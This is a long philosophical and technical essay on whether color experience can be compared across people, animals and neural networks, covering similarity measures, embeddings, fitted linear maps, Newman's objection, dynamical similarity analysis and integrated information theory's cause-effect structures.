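The graded view requires a measure of how alike two structures are, and different measures give different answers even about which of two systems is closer to a third. The view also assumes that small changes in structure make small changes in experience. Someone who thinks that topology matters most would reject this assumption for the last step in the chain.

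The alternative is to keep an exact criterion and treat the tolerance as part of the evidence. Two people's experiences are then the same only if their structures are exactly the same, as in Kawakita and colleagues' conjecture, and a small measured difference leaves it uncertain whether the structures match exactly. This avoids the chain problem because evidence of sameness doesn't have to be transitive. There can be good evidence that each neighboring pair has the same structure and conclusive evidence that the two ends of the chain don't.

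But the tolerance would then shrink as the data improved, and the personalized color spaces suggest that more data would reveal differences between most pairs of people. Requiring only the same rank order instead of isometry would hardly help, since 93 colors have 4,278 distances between them and two people are very unlikely to rank them all alike. Given holism, probably no two people would have the same experience of red, which would make "the same experience" a poor concept for comparing people, let alone people and machines.

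The two views are compatible. A structuralist can hold that exactly the same structure means exactly the same experience, and that small differences in structure make small differences in experience. Two people with typical vision would then probably not see exactly the same red, but perhaps very nearly the same, and how nearly would depend on the similarity measure.

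## Embedding and isomorphism between unequal structures

When two people rate the same 93 colors, every color in one table has a counterpart in the other. But a brain area or a network layer has far more states than there are colors. Even if each of a layer's 4,096 units could only be on or off, the layer would have about 10¹²³³ states. These can't all be paired one-to-one with colors, so a layer can't be isometric to a color space and can at most contain one.

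### Isomorphism, homomorphism and embedding

An isomorphism pairs the elements of two structures one to one, leaving none out, and preserves relations in both directions. A homomorphism only has to preserve relations from the first structure to the second. It may also map several elements to the same element and leave elements of the second structure unmatched. An embedding is an isomorphism between one structure and a part of another, which Kleiner calls an isomorphism onto the image.

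A homomorphism can preserve very little structure. Suppose one viewer finds only neighboring hues similar, while another finds all hues similar. Mapping each hue to itself is a homomorphism from the first viewer's structure to the second's, because any two hues that are similar for the first viewer are also similar for the second. Yet the second viewer's hues have no order. Lyre defines an isomorphism as a homomorphism that pairs all elements one to one, so these two structures would count as isomorphic. The usual definition avoids this by requiring the reverse mapping to preserve the relations too.

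Lyre proposes a homomorphism from neural states to qualities. It is many-to-one because brains are plastic and different neural states can realize the same quality. But a mapping that preserves distances can merge two points only if the distance between them is zero. So if two patterns of activity both correspond to the same red, the relevant measure of neural distance must place them at distance zero despite their differences.

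Kleiner prefers a mapping in the other direction, from qualities to neural states, because many neural states have nothing to do with experience. Neurons also stand in many relations, such as electrical ones, that have no counterpart among colors. A homomorphism that covers only some neural states and respects only some relations would allow for both facts, but Kleiner points out that one always exists, so the claim that there is one is empty. Lyre's requirement that every quality have at least one neural state helps a little, but any brain with enough states still meets it if the analyst may choose which relations to respect. An embedding of the color space is more demanding, because the chosen states must have the whole structure of the colors.

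### Two ways to contain a color space

A layer can contain a color space as a subset of its states. For example, the distances between its responses to 93 colored patches might exactly match the distances between those colors for a person, while its responses to faces and letters lie elsewhere. Procrustes distance tests for this containment if the analyst includes only the 93 responses.

The layer can also contain a color space as a projection, in which the right distances appear only after some dimensions are dropped. Suppose one unit responds to hue and another to shape, and three objects produce the responses (0, 0), (1, 5) and (3, 0). On the hue unit alone, the objects are at 0, 1 and 3, like the stimuli in system A. In the full space, the first and third objects, which differ most in hue, are the closest pair, at a distance of 3, while the other two distances are 5.1 and 5.4.

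A process that compares whole patterns of activity would find the color distances in the first case, but only a process that ignores shape would find them in the second. An analyst who claims containment by projection therefore has to say which dimensions to drop and why. A common method is to fit the projection to the desired result.

### Why a fitted linear map proves little

A linear map computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the units' activities. Suppose three colors evoke the responses (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in two units, *x* and *y*. The weighted sum *x* + 3*y* puts the colors at 0, 1 and 3, which is system A. The sum *x* + 10*y* puts them at 0, 1 and 10, which is system B, and 1.6*x* + 3*y* gives system C. The sum 3*x* + *y* swaps the positions of the second and third colors in system A. Linear maps can therefore produce all of these structures from the same responses.

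The general result follows from linear algebra. Let *X* be the table of responses to *N* stimuli, centered so that each unit's responses add up to zero. The centered responses can then vary in at most *N* − 1 independent directions. If they reach this limit, some linear map carries them exactly onto any arrangement of *N* points:

1. Each unit gives a list of *N* numbers that add up to zero. All possible lists of this kind form a space with *N* − 1 dimensions.
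2. Because the responses have *N* − 1 independent directions, weighted sums of the units' lists can produce every list in that space.
3. Each coordinate of the target arrangement, once centered, is also a list of *N* numbers that add up to zero. So some weighted sum of the units reproduces it.

In symbols, *XW* = *Y* has a solution *W* for every centered target *Y*.

The representations of 93 colors can span at most 92 dimensions, and a layer of 4,096 units is large enough for them to span all 92. A map from this layer into three dimensions has 12,288 adjustable weights and only has to reproduce 276 independent numbers. The analyst can fit human color space perfectly, but can do the same for a color space with red and green exchanged, or for 93 random points. A perfect fit therefore doesn't distinguish human color space from any other three-dimensional arrangement of the colors.

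Some layers don't reach the limit. If a layer computed only weighted sums of a screen's red, green and blue settings, its responses would vary in at most three directions, and a linear map could only rotate, stretch, shear or flatten the RGB cube. Nonlinear layers usually don't have this restriction, but some of the 92 directions may be so weak that the map has to magnify them enormously, along with any noise.

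### Held-out stimuli, restricted maps and fixed readouts

The obvious remedy is to fit the map on some colors and test it on others. A random arrangement will then fail the test, because the positions of the 70 colors used for fitting don't predict the positions of the other 23.

But this test can't establish that the distances are right. If a map correctly predicts the human color coordinates of new colors, dividing its lightness output by ten gives another map that correctly predicts a color space with lightness shrunk to a tenth. Success on held-out colors shows that a linear readout can recover hue, saturation and lightness, but not how much each contributes to the differences between colors. An inversion that moves neighboring colors to neighboring places might also pass the test.

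*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes a further problem with linear regression. Its output for a new stimulus is always a combination of the targets used in fitting. So if all the colors used in fitting have the same lightness, a centered regression will assign that lightness to every stimulus, including black, white and photographs of objects. The outputs may look like a neat color disk because the targets formed one.

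Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether accurate predictions on held-out images identify the right model. They fitted a linear map from each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments of pictured objects. With the most flexible maps, several networks predicted people's choices nearly as well as the noise in those choices allowed, and none was significantly better than all the others.

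They then replaced the people with one of the fitted networks, which produced artificial choices as variable as human ones. To test whether they could identify the source of these choices, they fitted a new map for each of the 20 networks, including the source, and selected the network that best predicted choices about new images. Even with 4.2 million training trials, they selected the true source less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000 trials, less than half the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, since they often selected one version of CLIP when another network had produced the data.

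Differences in the number of weights don't explain this, because results didn't improve when every network had the same number. Networks whose geometry had changed most in the initial fit to human data were harder to identify as the source, as one would expect if the map supplies much of the human-like structure.

Avitan and Golan also tried more restricted maps, including one that only gives each unit its own weight and one limited to ten output dimensions. More flexible maps improved the networks' predictions of human choices but made it harder to tell which network had produced the data. They suggest basing the restrictions on biology or on how people differ from one another. The natural restriction for preserving relative distances is to allow only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, as Procrustes does, so that the map can't create a color structure that the responses lack.

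A fixed readout avoids the problem differently: the analyst chooses the weights without using color judgments, for example by taking those that the network's next layer already applies. Ordinary RSA fits no weights at all, and *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) contrasts this with regression, which adjusts the weights to improve the match. Avitan and Golan consider a high score unlikely to arise by chance when nobody has fitted the model to the data. A fixed readout that yields human color distances is therefore much better evidence than a fitted one, provided that the analyst didn't try hundreds of readouts first.

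### Newman's objection

With no restriction on the mapping, the responses don't even have to be independent. Suppose we pair each of five coins with a different one of five colors and define the "coin difference" between two coins as the difference between their colors. The coins then have exactly the same structure as the colors, and the relation exists in the mathematical sense, as a list of pairs of coins with a number for each pair.

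Newman used this kind of construction against Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the physical world. If we know only that *some* relation gives a set of things a certain structure, we know nothing about those things except how many there are. Russell largely conceded the point in a letter of April 1928, saying he had always assumed some spatial and temporal continuity between perceptions and the world.

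The claim that a network's states have the structure of human color space is therefore trivial until we say which relation among the states we mean. With people, we can pick out the relation by pointing to two color patches and saying we mean how alike they look. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that this doesn't work for nonhuman systems, which either have no suitable language or, like language models, don't use language as we do. A theory that covers them has to specify the structure abstractly, and then Newman's objection applies in full.

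Lyre develops Russell's answer. Two taps at different places on your arm activate different nerve fibers, one after the other. The mechanical force of the taps doesn't enter the nervous system, but their order and separation do, so some relations in the brain are the same in kind as relations in the world. Overlaps between the senses connect other qualities to these relations. For instance, a black surface in the sun looks dark and feels hot.

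As Kleiner notes, this answer concerns what a subject can know about the world, not what a scientist means by attributing a structure to experience. It is also of limited help with color, since the similarity of orange to red is not a spatial or temporal relation. Lyre accepts that neural maps of color refer to the world only indirectly. Spatial and temporal relations can give some neural relations a definite meaning without determining which neural distances are color similarities.

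Kleiner's own reply is to require that each mathematical relation correspond to something in experience. Matching the number of things related is too weak a requirement, because very different relations can hold between pairs. Kleiner therefore uses the test developed with Ludwig, which requires the experienced relation to persist through exactly the changes that preserve the mathematical one. An arbitrary relation among colors, copied from a list as in the coin example, will normally fail because nothing in experience changes with it.

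This reply is awkward for structuralists. Kleiner argues that no single relation can pass the test if its only automorphism is the identity, and accepts this because structure is meaningful only to the extent that variations can probe it. But by Kleiner's other condition, structuralism about color requires that color space as a whole have no automorphism except the identity. Both conditions can hold only if color space has several relations, each with symmetries of its own, and only the identity preserves them all. Similarity in hue and similarity in lightness are possible candidates, since exchanging two equally light colors preserves all differences in lightness but usually not those in hue. A single rating of overall similarity, which most color experiments collect, would fail the test if human color space is as asymmetric as it seems.

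Another reply, which David Lewis introduced and Chalmers endorses, is to count only natural relations. Kleiner objects that scientists' views of what is natural may change, and that experience doesn't come with mathematical relations already in it. The restriction is still useful for brains and networks, where a distance that affects later processing is a better candidate for a natural relation than one that exists only because an analyst defined it.

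### Mapping a structure and explaining it

Kleiner argues that finding an embedding of human color space in a brain area, even without fitting and with a reasonable relation, wouldn't explain why colors have the structure they do. A structure-preserving map takes points to points, and it can be checked only if both structures are given. If only one is given, any mapping will do, because one can define the other structure to fit. The map also doesn't determine how the colors would have differed if the brain had been different, which most accounts of explanation require. Kleiner compares this with a computer game, whose code determines the visual scene without having the same structure as the scene.

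This criticism matters little when we compare two people's ratings, because we have both structures and need only check whether they match. It matters much more for a machine or an animal, for which we have only the internal structure. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, which defends a mapping from experience to a subset of neural structures, accepts that finding the structure of experience requires some first-person access, however indirect.

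A structuralist could propose a general rule, such as "the experienced difference between two colors is proportional to the distance between their responses in V4". This rule predicts a new person's color space and how that space would change if the responses changed. Researchers can test it on people who report what they see. Applying it to a network, which has no V4, requires a further assumption about which layer plays the same role.

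### Human colors inside a larger space

Structuralists disagree about whether a larger space that contains an exact copy of human color space also contains human colors. Holist structuralists hold that an experience's relations to *all* other experiences fix its character, so adding experiences to the space can change those already in it. Local structuralists hold that relations within some part of the space are enough, so the copied colors can stay the same whatever surrounds them.

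Some people may have such a larger space. A few women have four types of cone cell instead of three, and in 2010 Gabriele Jordan and colleagues reported tests of 24 of them. One, known as cDa29, reliably distinguished an orange light from mixtures of red and green light that people with typical vision can't tell apart from it. She might see finer shades of familiar colors, or a new hue. Thompson, in *Novel Colours* (1992), defines a novel color as one whose hue resembles red, green, yellow and blue but is not reddish, greenish, yellowish or bluish.

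The best argument that she saw a new hue is that she couldn't match the orange light to *any* mixture of red and green. Those mixtures run continuously from red through orange and yellow to green, with no gap where an unfamiliar shade of orange could fit. The argument is not conclusive, since the light and the mixtures might have looked different to her in saturation instead of hue.

Suppose she does see a new hue, and her color space has four dimensions, with a three-dimensional slice that is isometric to a typical viewer's space. On the local view, she sees all of our colors and some others. On the holist view, her red is not our red, because it also has relations to hues that we never see. The common claim that such people see "more colors" than the rest of us therefore already favors the local view.

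Dichromats are the reverse case. The color space of an idealized red-green dichromat fits inside a typical viewer's as the slice that contains blues, yellows and grays. A projection that discards the difference between red and green also reduces the typical space to the dichromat's. On the local view, a dichromat's blue can be the same as a typical viewer's. Lyre, who compares the structure of experience to an elastic web, denies that it is.

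Lyre gives a similar example from hearing. As people age, they stop hearing the highest pitches, so their range of pitches becomes part of their earlier range. Lyre holds that a tone that once sounded merely high now sounds very high, because it is near the new upper end. People rarely notice, since the whole structure has changed together.

Holism is hard to test by asking people. In 2009 researchers reported that they had given two adult squirrel monkeys with only two cone types the gene for a third, and that after about five months the monkeys could tell red from green. If a person had this treatment, we could ask whether blue looked different afterward. Holism predicts that it would, and the local view predicts that it wouldn't. But if changes to the whole web tend to go unnoticed, a holist could explain away a "no" by saying that the person hadn't noticed the change.

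A different problem for the local view is that a small structure can often fit into a larger one in several places. If a creature saw only three evenly spaced shades, they could correspond to black, gray and white, or to three evenly spaced steps from blue to yellow. If fitting into human color space were enough to make two experiences the same, the creature's first shade would look both black and blue. A local structuralist therefore has to require that the smaller structure fit in only one place. A dichromat's whole color space might meet this condition because it is larger and more irregular, but a few colors often won't.

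Holists who accept graded structuralism can say that a tetrachromat's red is very similar to ours but not exactly the same, although they still have to say how much weight to give distant relations.

A brain's surplus states aren't in themselves a problem for a holist, because only relations to other *experiences* count. Most possible patterns of activity in a person's visual cortex may never occur or never become conscious. If a network contains an exact copy of human color space, a holist first has to know which of its other states, if any, are experiences. If none are, the copy is the whole quality space, and its red could be the same as ours. If the network also experiences infrared, its red is different. Structuralism alone doesn't determine which is the case.

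## Comparing dynamics instead of static geometry

A scale played upward and then downward has the same notes and the same differences between them, but the two performances sound different. A dissimilarity matrix with one row per note is the same for both, because it contains the distances between a system's states but not which state follows which, or the rule that produces the sequence. That rule also determines how the system would respond to a disturbance.

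### Same states, different rules

Imagine two systems whose states are the six hues of the even circle. At each tick, the one-step system moves one place around the circle, so it has a single loop through all six states, from red to yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta and back to red. The two-step system moves two places, so it has two separate loops of three states, one from red to green to blue and back to red, and the other from yellow to cyan to magenta and back to yellow. A static measure that pairs states by hue still gives the two systems a perfect score, because they have the same states at the same distances.

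A lopsided system moves one place per tick, but its state for blue lies extremely far from its other five states. Its linear CKA with the one-step system is therefore low, although both systems follow the same rule.

Mathematicians compare such systems by topological conjugacy. Let *f* be the rule that takes each state of one system to its next state, and let *g* be the rule of the other. The systems are conjugate if some homeomorphism *h* between their state spaces satisfies

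*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*

When two systems are conjugate, stepping the first and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then stepping the second. The one-step and lopsided systems are conjugate, with each hue paired with itself. The one-step and two-step systems aren't, because a conjugacy matches each loop with a loop of the same length.

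Conjugacy requires a homeomorphism *h* that preserves the order in which states follow one another, but *h* need not preserve distances. If no state ever changes in either system, every homeomorphism meets the order condition, so conjugacy is the same as homeomorphism. Two sets of states can be isometric or their dynamics can be conjugate, but neither guarantees the other. To preserve both distances and transitions, one can require *h* to be an isometry as well.

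Two systems can be conjugate even if they change at different rates. Suppose that one person's afterimage loses half its strength every second and another's loses two thirds. Raising the strength to the power 1.585 turns the first rule into the second, because 2 to that power is about 3. The two rules are therefore conjugate, although the second afterimage fades faster.

For continuous motion, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, use smooth orbital equivalence, which requires a smooth change of coordinates that maps the paths of one system onto those of the other but lets the speed along the paths differ. A stricter standard that also requires the speeds to match does distinguish the two afterimages, because a smooth change of coordinates can't alter the rate of decay near zero.

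### Recurrent networks with shared fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues reported the first clear case of trained networks with different geometry but similar dynamics. They studied recurrent networks, in which each state depends on the previous state and the new input. They trained 96 configurations from 30 random starts each, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. The configurations differed in architecture, activation function (how a unit turns its input into output), size and regularization.

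In one task, three channels carried occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep reporting the latest pulse on each channel, so it had to be able to remember any of eight combinations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks' responses using a version of CCA that first drops weak directions. The networks grouped by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

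They then looked for fixed points, states that the network's rule leaves unchanged. A typical network stored each of the eight memories as a stable fixed point at a corner of a cube, with unstable fixed points in between that routed activity from one memory to another. To compare networks, they nudged each network away from each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting tables of transition probabilities were much more alike across architectures than the geometries were.

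The evidence for shared dynamics was weaker in a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals. All architectures used an approximate line of fixed points, but the networks still grouped by activation function in the topology of this line, and some architectures spread the addition over more dimensions. Results on this task are also a reason for caution about static measures, which placed trained networks with one activation function closer, on average, to *untrained* networks with that function than to trained networks with the other.

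Fixed points can be compared only between networks that have the same number of them. In the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with an unusual number, less than 10% of them, which removed some of the real variation before the comparison. Networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a range of solutions, only some of which encoded information in the phase of an oscillation.

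Even when the fixed points match, they provide little information about similarity. If the eight memories were eight colors, two networks could have identical transitions between them while one represented orange as closer to red and the other represented it as closer to green.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to a network's equations or the ability to disturb it. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings. It has three steps:

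1. Delay embedding. Combine each measurement with several earlier ones into one long list. A single photograph of a pendulum doesn't show which way it is swinging, but two in a row do. With enough delays, the lists can recover the full state even if the researcher recorded only part of the system.
2. Fitting an operator. Keep the *r* strongest directions of variation in these lists, and find the matrix *A* that best predicts each point from the one before, so that *v*(*t* + 1) ≈ *Av*(*t*). The system itself can be nonlinear. By a result of Bernard Koopman from 1931, the right functions of its state, usually infinitely many, evolve linearly, and *A* is a finite approximation of that evolution.
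3. Alignment. Find the rotation or reflection *C* that brings the two operators as close together as possible:

*d* = min ‖*A*₁ − *CA*₂*C*⁻¹‖

Procrustes alignment multiplies a set of points by *C* once. DSA transforms an operator, which maps points to points, so it has to convert a point into the other system's coordinates, apply that system's operator and convert the result back.

The operators for the one-step and two-step systems are rotations by 60° and 120°, and the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. The distance between the one-step system and a copy that runs backward is zero, because a reflection turns one rotation into the other. DSA doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish between moving from red toward yellow and moving from red toward magenta.

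Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA against Procrustes distance in four main cases:

| Case | Procrustes | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on the memory task | grouped by architecture | nearly identical |
| Three decision mechanisms with the same average paths | hard to separate | almost perfectly separated |
| Ring of states bent into other shapes | distance grew | distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12 |
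| Line of states gradually closed into a ring | not specific to the closing | near zero, then a jump to almost π/2 |

The three decision mechanisms responded differently to disturbances. One settled into either of two states, another could rest anywhere along a line, and the third always drifted back to a single point. Ostrow and colleagues adjusted the inputs so that the average paths looked the same. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) could still tell the mechanisms apart because random noise kept disturbing the systems, which revealed their different responses.

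However, Procrustes received only the averages, which contain almost none of this information. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* shows, in two examples, that a shape measure that does not explicitly model time can distinguish noisy dynamics if it also compares the fluctuations around the average. But *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) gives an example where comparing the averages and the noise at each moment is not enough, and the measure must also compare how the noise at one moment relates to the noise at later ones.

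### Criticisms and extensions of DSA

DSA's alignment doesn't correspond exactly to conjugacy. For example, the operators for the fading afterimages are the single numbers 1/2 and 1/3, so the distance between them is 1/6 even though the two rules are conjugate. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond DSA* that a zero distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

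Two systems can be conjugate and still have a nonzero DSA distance. One demonstration uses a system whose states all shrink toward a center and describes it in increasingly wavy coordinates. The dynamics stayed the same, so a test of conjugacy should have given zero throughout, but DSA's distance, after rescaling, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

Matching operators are not sufficient for two systems to be conjugate. Suppose one system's state is an endless record of coin tosses, and its rule moves along the record by one toss. Another system does the same with rolls of a three-sided die. Even the exact, infinite operators of these systems match after a generalized rotation. But a conjugacy would have to pair the records that repeat every *n* places one to one, and there are 2ⁿ such records of tosses and 3ⁿ of rolls.

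Godara and colleagues propose considering only alignments that come from an actual relabeling of states. In the test with wavy coordinates, their method's distance never rose above about 0.08, but they had supplied a family of relabelings that included the correct one, which nobody could do for a brain. Chen and colleagues train a neural network to find the change of coordinates. This avoids approximating the dynamics with a linear operator, but it requires the systems' equations of motion, so for a brain one must first fit a model to the recordings.

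DSA's settings can also change the result. With too few delays, the operator misses part of the dynamics. The operator also includes noise if its rank *r* is too high and loses information if *r* is too low. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that chooses the rank automatically and speeds up the alignment.

For perception, the most serious limitation of DSA is that it treats a system as running by itself. When someone watches a patch change from red to orange, much of the change in brain activity comes from the patch. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that fits *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), where *u* is the input, and compares the internal rule, *A*, separately from the input's effect, *B*. Huang and Rajan applied it to simulated flies that had learned, with varying success, to track an odor. The five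 best and five worst trackers differed clearly in how the input affected them, but not significantly in their internal rules. "The same dynamics" is therefore ambiguous, and a theory of color experience has to specify whether the response to light is part of the structure.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared geometry and dynamics in recurrent networks and state-space models on a task that required remembering two angles. The state-space models have linear internal dynamics with nonlinear steps between blocks. By RSA, a trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. By DSA, untrained recurrent networks were the most similar to trained state-space models. Metric similarity analysis, with time as an extra dimension of the surface, gave scores that reflected both architecture and training. This is only one task, but it suggests that neither a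 static score nor a dynamical one should be used alone.

### Whether experience includes transitions

The philosophical argument for dynamics is that experience is extended in time. A listener hears each note of a rising scale as higher than the one before, and William James described the experienced present as spanning a short stretch of time. If the same momentary states can occur in different orders, and the orders feel different, then those states and the distances between them don't determine the experience. A structuralist should therefore include transitions among the relations that determine it.

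*Towards a computational theory of experience* (Fekete and Edelman, 2011) sets out an early theory of this kind, which *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)* (Moyal, Fekete and Edelman, 2019) develops. In the theory, an experience is a system's path through its macrostates, which are broad regions of activity whose boundaries the system's own dynamics maintain. The structure of experience has to be isomorphic to the macrostates together with their transitions. In the earlier version, it was enough for two systems' trajectory spaces, the sets of all paths they could take in a given time, to have the same topology. Moyal and colleagues want experiments to test this where possible.

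Closer to Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* summarizes a more recent proposal, which identifies consciousness with a process that unfolds over time rather than with any static neural state. Delay embedding, the first step of DSA, is central to the proposed mechanism.

Transitions alone can't be sufficient for sameness of experience, because a clock hand that stops at six positions is conjugate to the one-step hue system. But adding transitions to distances can help structuralists deal with inverted spectra. Of the twelve isometries of the evenly spaced hue circle, only the six rotations also preserve the one-step rule, since a reflection reverses its direction. How much this helps depends on the rule. If each hue instead led to its opposite, as roughly happens with afterimages, all twelve isometries would preserve the rule.

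A structuralist about similarity can reply that dynamics matter only because they determine which similarities people experience. The rising and falling scales are themselves two experiences, and listeners can rate how different they are. A table with one row per melody would therefore reflect the order of the notes without listing any transitions. On this view, two brains with different dynamics would have the same experiences if their tables matched for every note, melody and movement.

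This reply seems right about any order that a listener can notice, because the listener could use that order in judging similarity. Applying it would be laborious, though, because the 93 colors form 8,649 sequences of two, and comparing every pair of these sequences would take about 37 million judgments.

The two sides disagree more deeply about transitions that never happen. Even if two of the decision mechanisms follow exactly the same path on an undisturbed trial, they would respond differently to a nudge, so their trajectory spaces differ. Such unrealized possibilities also matter in theories based on causal structure. Holists can't easily reject the odd-seeming idea that a path not taken could affect what someone experiences now, since they already hold that colors nobody is currently seeing affect what red is like.

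### Systems that compute in steps

If dynamics matter only by affecting similarity, it makes no difference whether a system changes continuously or in steps. A feedforward network, which passes each image through its layers once and keeps no memory, could then have the same color structure as a person.

If transitions matter, a comparison between a brain and a digital network needs a common notion of a step. Researchers can sample the continuous system at regular intervals, but some stepwise rules can't come from sampling a continuous system with the same number of dimensions. For example, suppose a quantity halves and changes sign at every step, going from 8 to −4 to 2 to −1. A single quantity that changed continuously by a fixed rule would have to pass through zero to change sign, but it would stay at zero once it got there, because halving zero and changing its sign gives zero. With a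 second dimension, the continuous system could spiral around zero instead, so the stepwise system would match only part of it.

For a language model, the step could be one layer or one token. Conjugacy assumes that the same rule applies at every step, so it fits tokens better, since each layer applies a different transformation. But someone who thinks that experience depends on processing within a single token would treat each layer as a step.

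Moyal and colleagues exclude familiar digital computers altogether. Their main reason is that people decide by convention which voltages stand for which symbols, so a computer's representational states aren't intrinsic to it. That computers work in steps is not their main objection, since they describe brain activity itself as moving between nearly discrete macrostates. The argument from convention is doubtful as it stands, because even if it is a convention that a high voltage means 1, the circuit itself keeps high and low voltages apart, much as a brain's dynamics are supposed to maintain its macrostates. Their theory might then assign a structure to the chip's electrical activity, though not necessarily the structure of the network that the chip simulates.

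Comparing rates also requires choosing a unit of time. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (Germain, Flamary and colleagues, 2025) converts rates per step into rates per unit of time, so that recordings of one system at different sampling frequencies match. But if a computer simulates a brain at a tenth of its speed, the rates per second differ by a factor of ten, while the rates per simulated second agree. This uniform slowdown is like doubling every color difference. Anyone who thinks the slowdown would leave experience unchanged should compare rates only up to a common factor.

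## Cause-effect structure as a rival to representational geometry

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since 2004, also makes experience depend on what a system would do if someone disturbed it. Its advocates agree with structuralists that structure fixes the character of an experience, but they locate that structure in the causal powers that a system's parts have over one another at a given moment. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, claim that an experience is identical to this cause-effect structure. If they are right, similarity ratings and neural responses are at best indirect evidence about it.

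### Two units that copy each other

Suppose that units A and B can each be on or off, and that at every step each copies the other's previous state. Right now A is on and B is off.

The analyst must first find which units form a single system. This requires the probability of every next state given every current state, as if someone had set the units to each state in turn. The analyst then cuts connections and measures how much less the current state determines about the previous and next ones. The loss under the least damaging cut, with an adjustment for the number of connections, is the system's integrated information, φₛ. A set of units with a higher φₛ than any overlapping set is a complex, and on this theory only complexes have experiences. Neither A nor B affects itself, so each has a φₛ of zero alone, and the pair is the complex.

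The next step examines every subset of the complex:

- A is on, so B was on one step ago and will be on at the next step.
- B is off, so A was off one step ago and will be off at the next step.
- A and B together determine nothing that they don't determine separately.

A distinction is a subset of units in its current state, together with the cause and effect that the subset specifies as a whole. The pair has two distinctions, one from A and one from B. A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that concern the same unit in the same state. A's cause and effect overlap because both concern B being on, and B's cause and effect overlap in the same way. A's distinction does not overlap with B's.

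The Φ-structure of a complex is the full set of its distinctions and relations. This one has two of each. Each of these components has a value that measures how much would be lost by breaking it up. Here all four values are 1, and their sum, Φ, is 4. IIT treats Φ as the quantity of experience and the arrangement of the components as its quality. In Albantakis and colleagues' own two-unit example, the units are noisy and also influence themselves. Under those conditions, the two units also jointly specify a third distinction, and a relation binds it to the distinction specified by one of the units alone.

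### What the distances leave out

A dissimilarity matrix needs at least two stimuli, but a Φ-structure belongs to a single state and needs none. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) gives the Φ-structure of a model system disconnected from its environment, as in a dream, with 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations. The structure still depends on the system's other possible states, because the probabilities depend on what the system would do in each of them, but it doesn't require comparing the present experience with others.

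Silent units can also affect the cause-effect structure. Albantakis and colleagues analyzed a network of five units with 21 distinctions and a Φ of 10.79. When they switched one unit off, the number of distinctions hardly changed, and Φ rose somewhat. When they instead fixed the unit permanently off, the unit dropped out of the complex, leaving 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31. Representational geometry can't capture this difference, because a neuron that stays silent for all 93 colors adds nothing to the distance between any two of them, whether or not it could have fired.

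A Φ-structure depends on how units act on one another, while a dissimilarity matrix depends on how they respond to stimuli. *Of maps and grids* compares two model systems, a map and a grid, that can both turn an eye toward a bright dot. Both represent the dot's position on the retina, but only the grid has connections between neighboring units. According to IIT, those connections make space feel extended, so only the grid could experience space.

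Unfolding a recurrent network gives an even sharper case. Suppose 100 recurrent units process a patch of color for five steps. We can build five layers of 100 units each and connect successive layers with the same weights that the recurrent network uses between successive steps. Each unit in the fifth layer then responds to every color exactly as the corresponding recurrent unit does at the fifth step. Because the responses are identical, so are the dissimilarity matrices, and RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all indicate a perfect match. But no unit in the layered network can affect an earlier layer, so the network's φₛ is zero, as it is for every purely feedforward system. On this theory, the network as a whole therefore experiences nothing.

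Matching dynamics doesn't guarantee matching Φ-structures either. Albantakis and colleagues describe three systems of three units that count eight coins and then give a signal. All three pass through a cycle of eight states in the same way, so they are conjugate, but their units are connected differently:

| Coin counter | φₛ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | one complex with a Φ of 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | one complex with a Φ of 3.64 |
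| Third | 0 | two smaller complexes, each with a low Φ |

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned the possibility of unfolding into an argument against IIT and every other theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure:

1. For any recurrent system that works in discrete steps, some feedforward system behaves in exactly the same way.
2. Experiments on consciousness depend on behavior, above all on what people report.
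3. So no experiment can show that the recurrent system is conscious and the feedforward one isn't.
4. A theory on which they differ is therefore either false or untestable.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) attributes the problem to the lack of a necessary link between the process that supposedly produces consciousness and a system's inputs and outputs. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) raises a related objection, that anyone who accepts Φ as the right measure will interpret every result to fit it. If the unfolded network reported seeing red, for example, a defender of IIT would call the report false.

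Albantakis and colleagues accept that the two systems can behave alike but deny that this makes them alike in experience. They think a digital computer could likewise, in principle, perform any function of a conscious person while experiencing nothing, or nothing much like what we experience. IIT's defenders propose to test the theory first on people, who can report their experiences, and to extend it to other systems only if it succeeds there.

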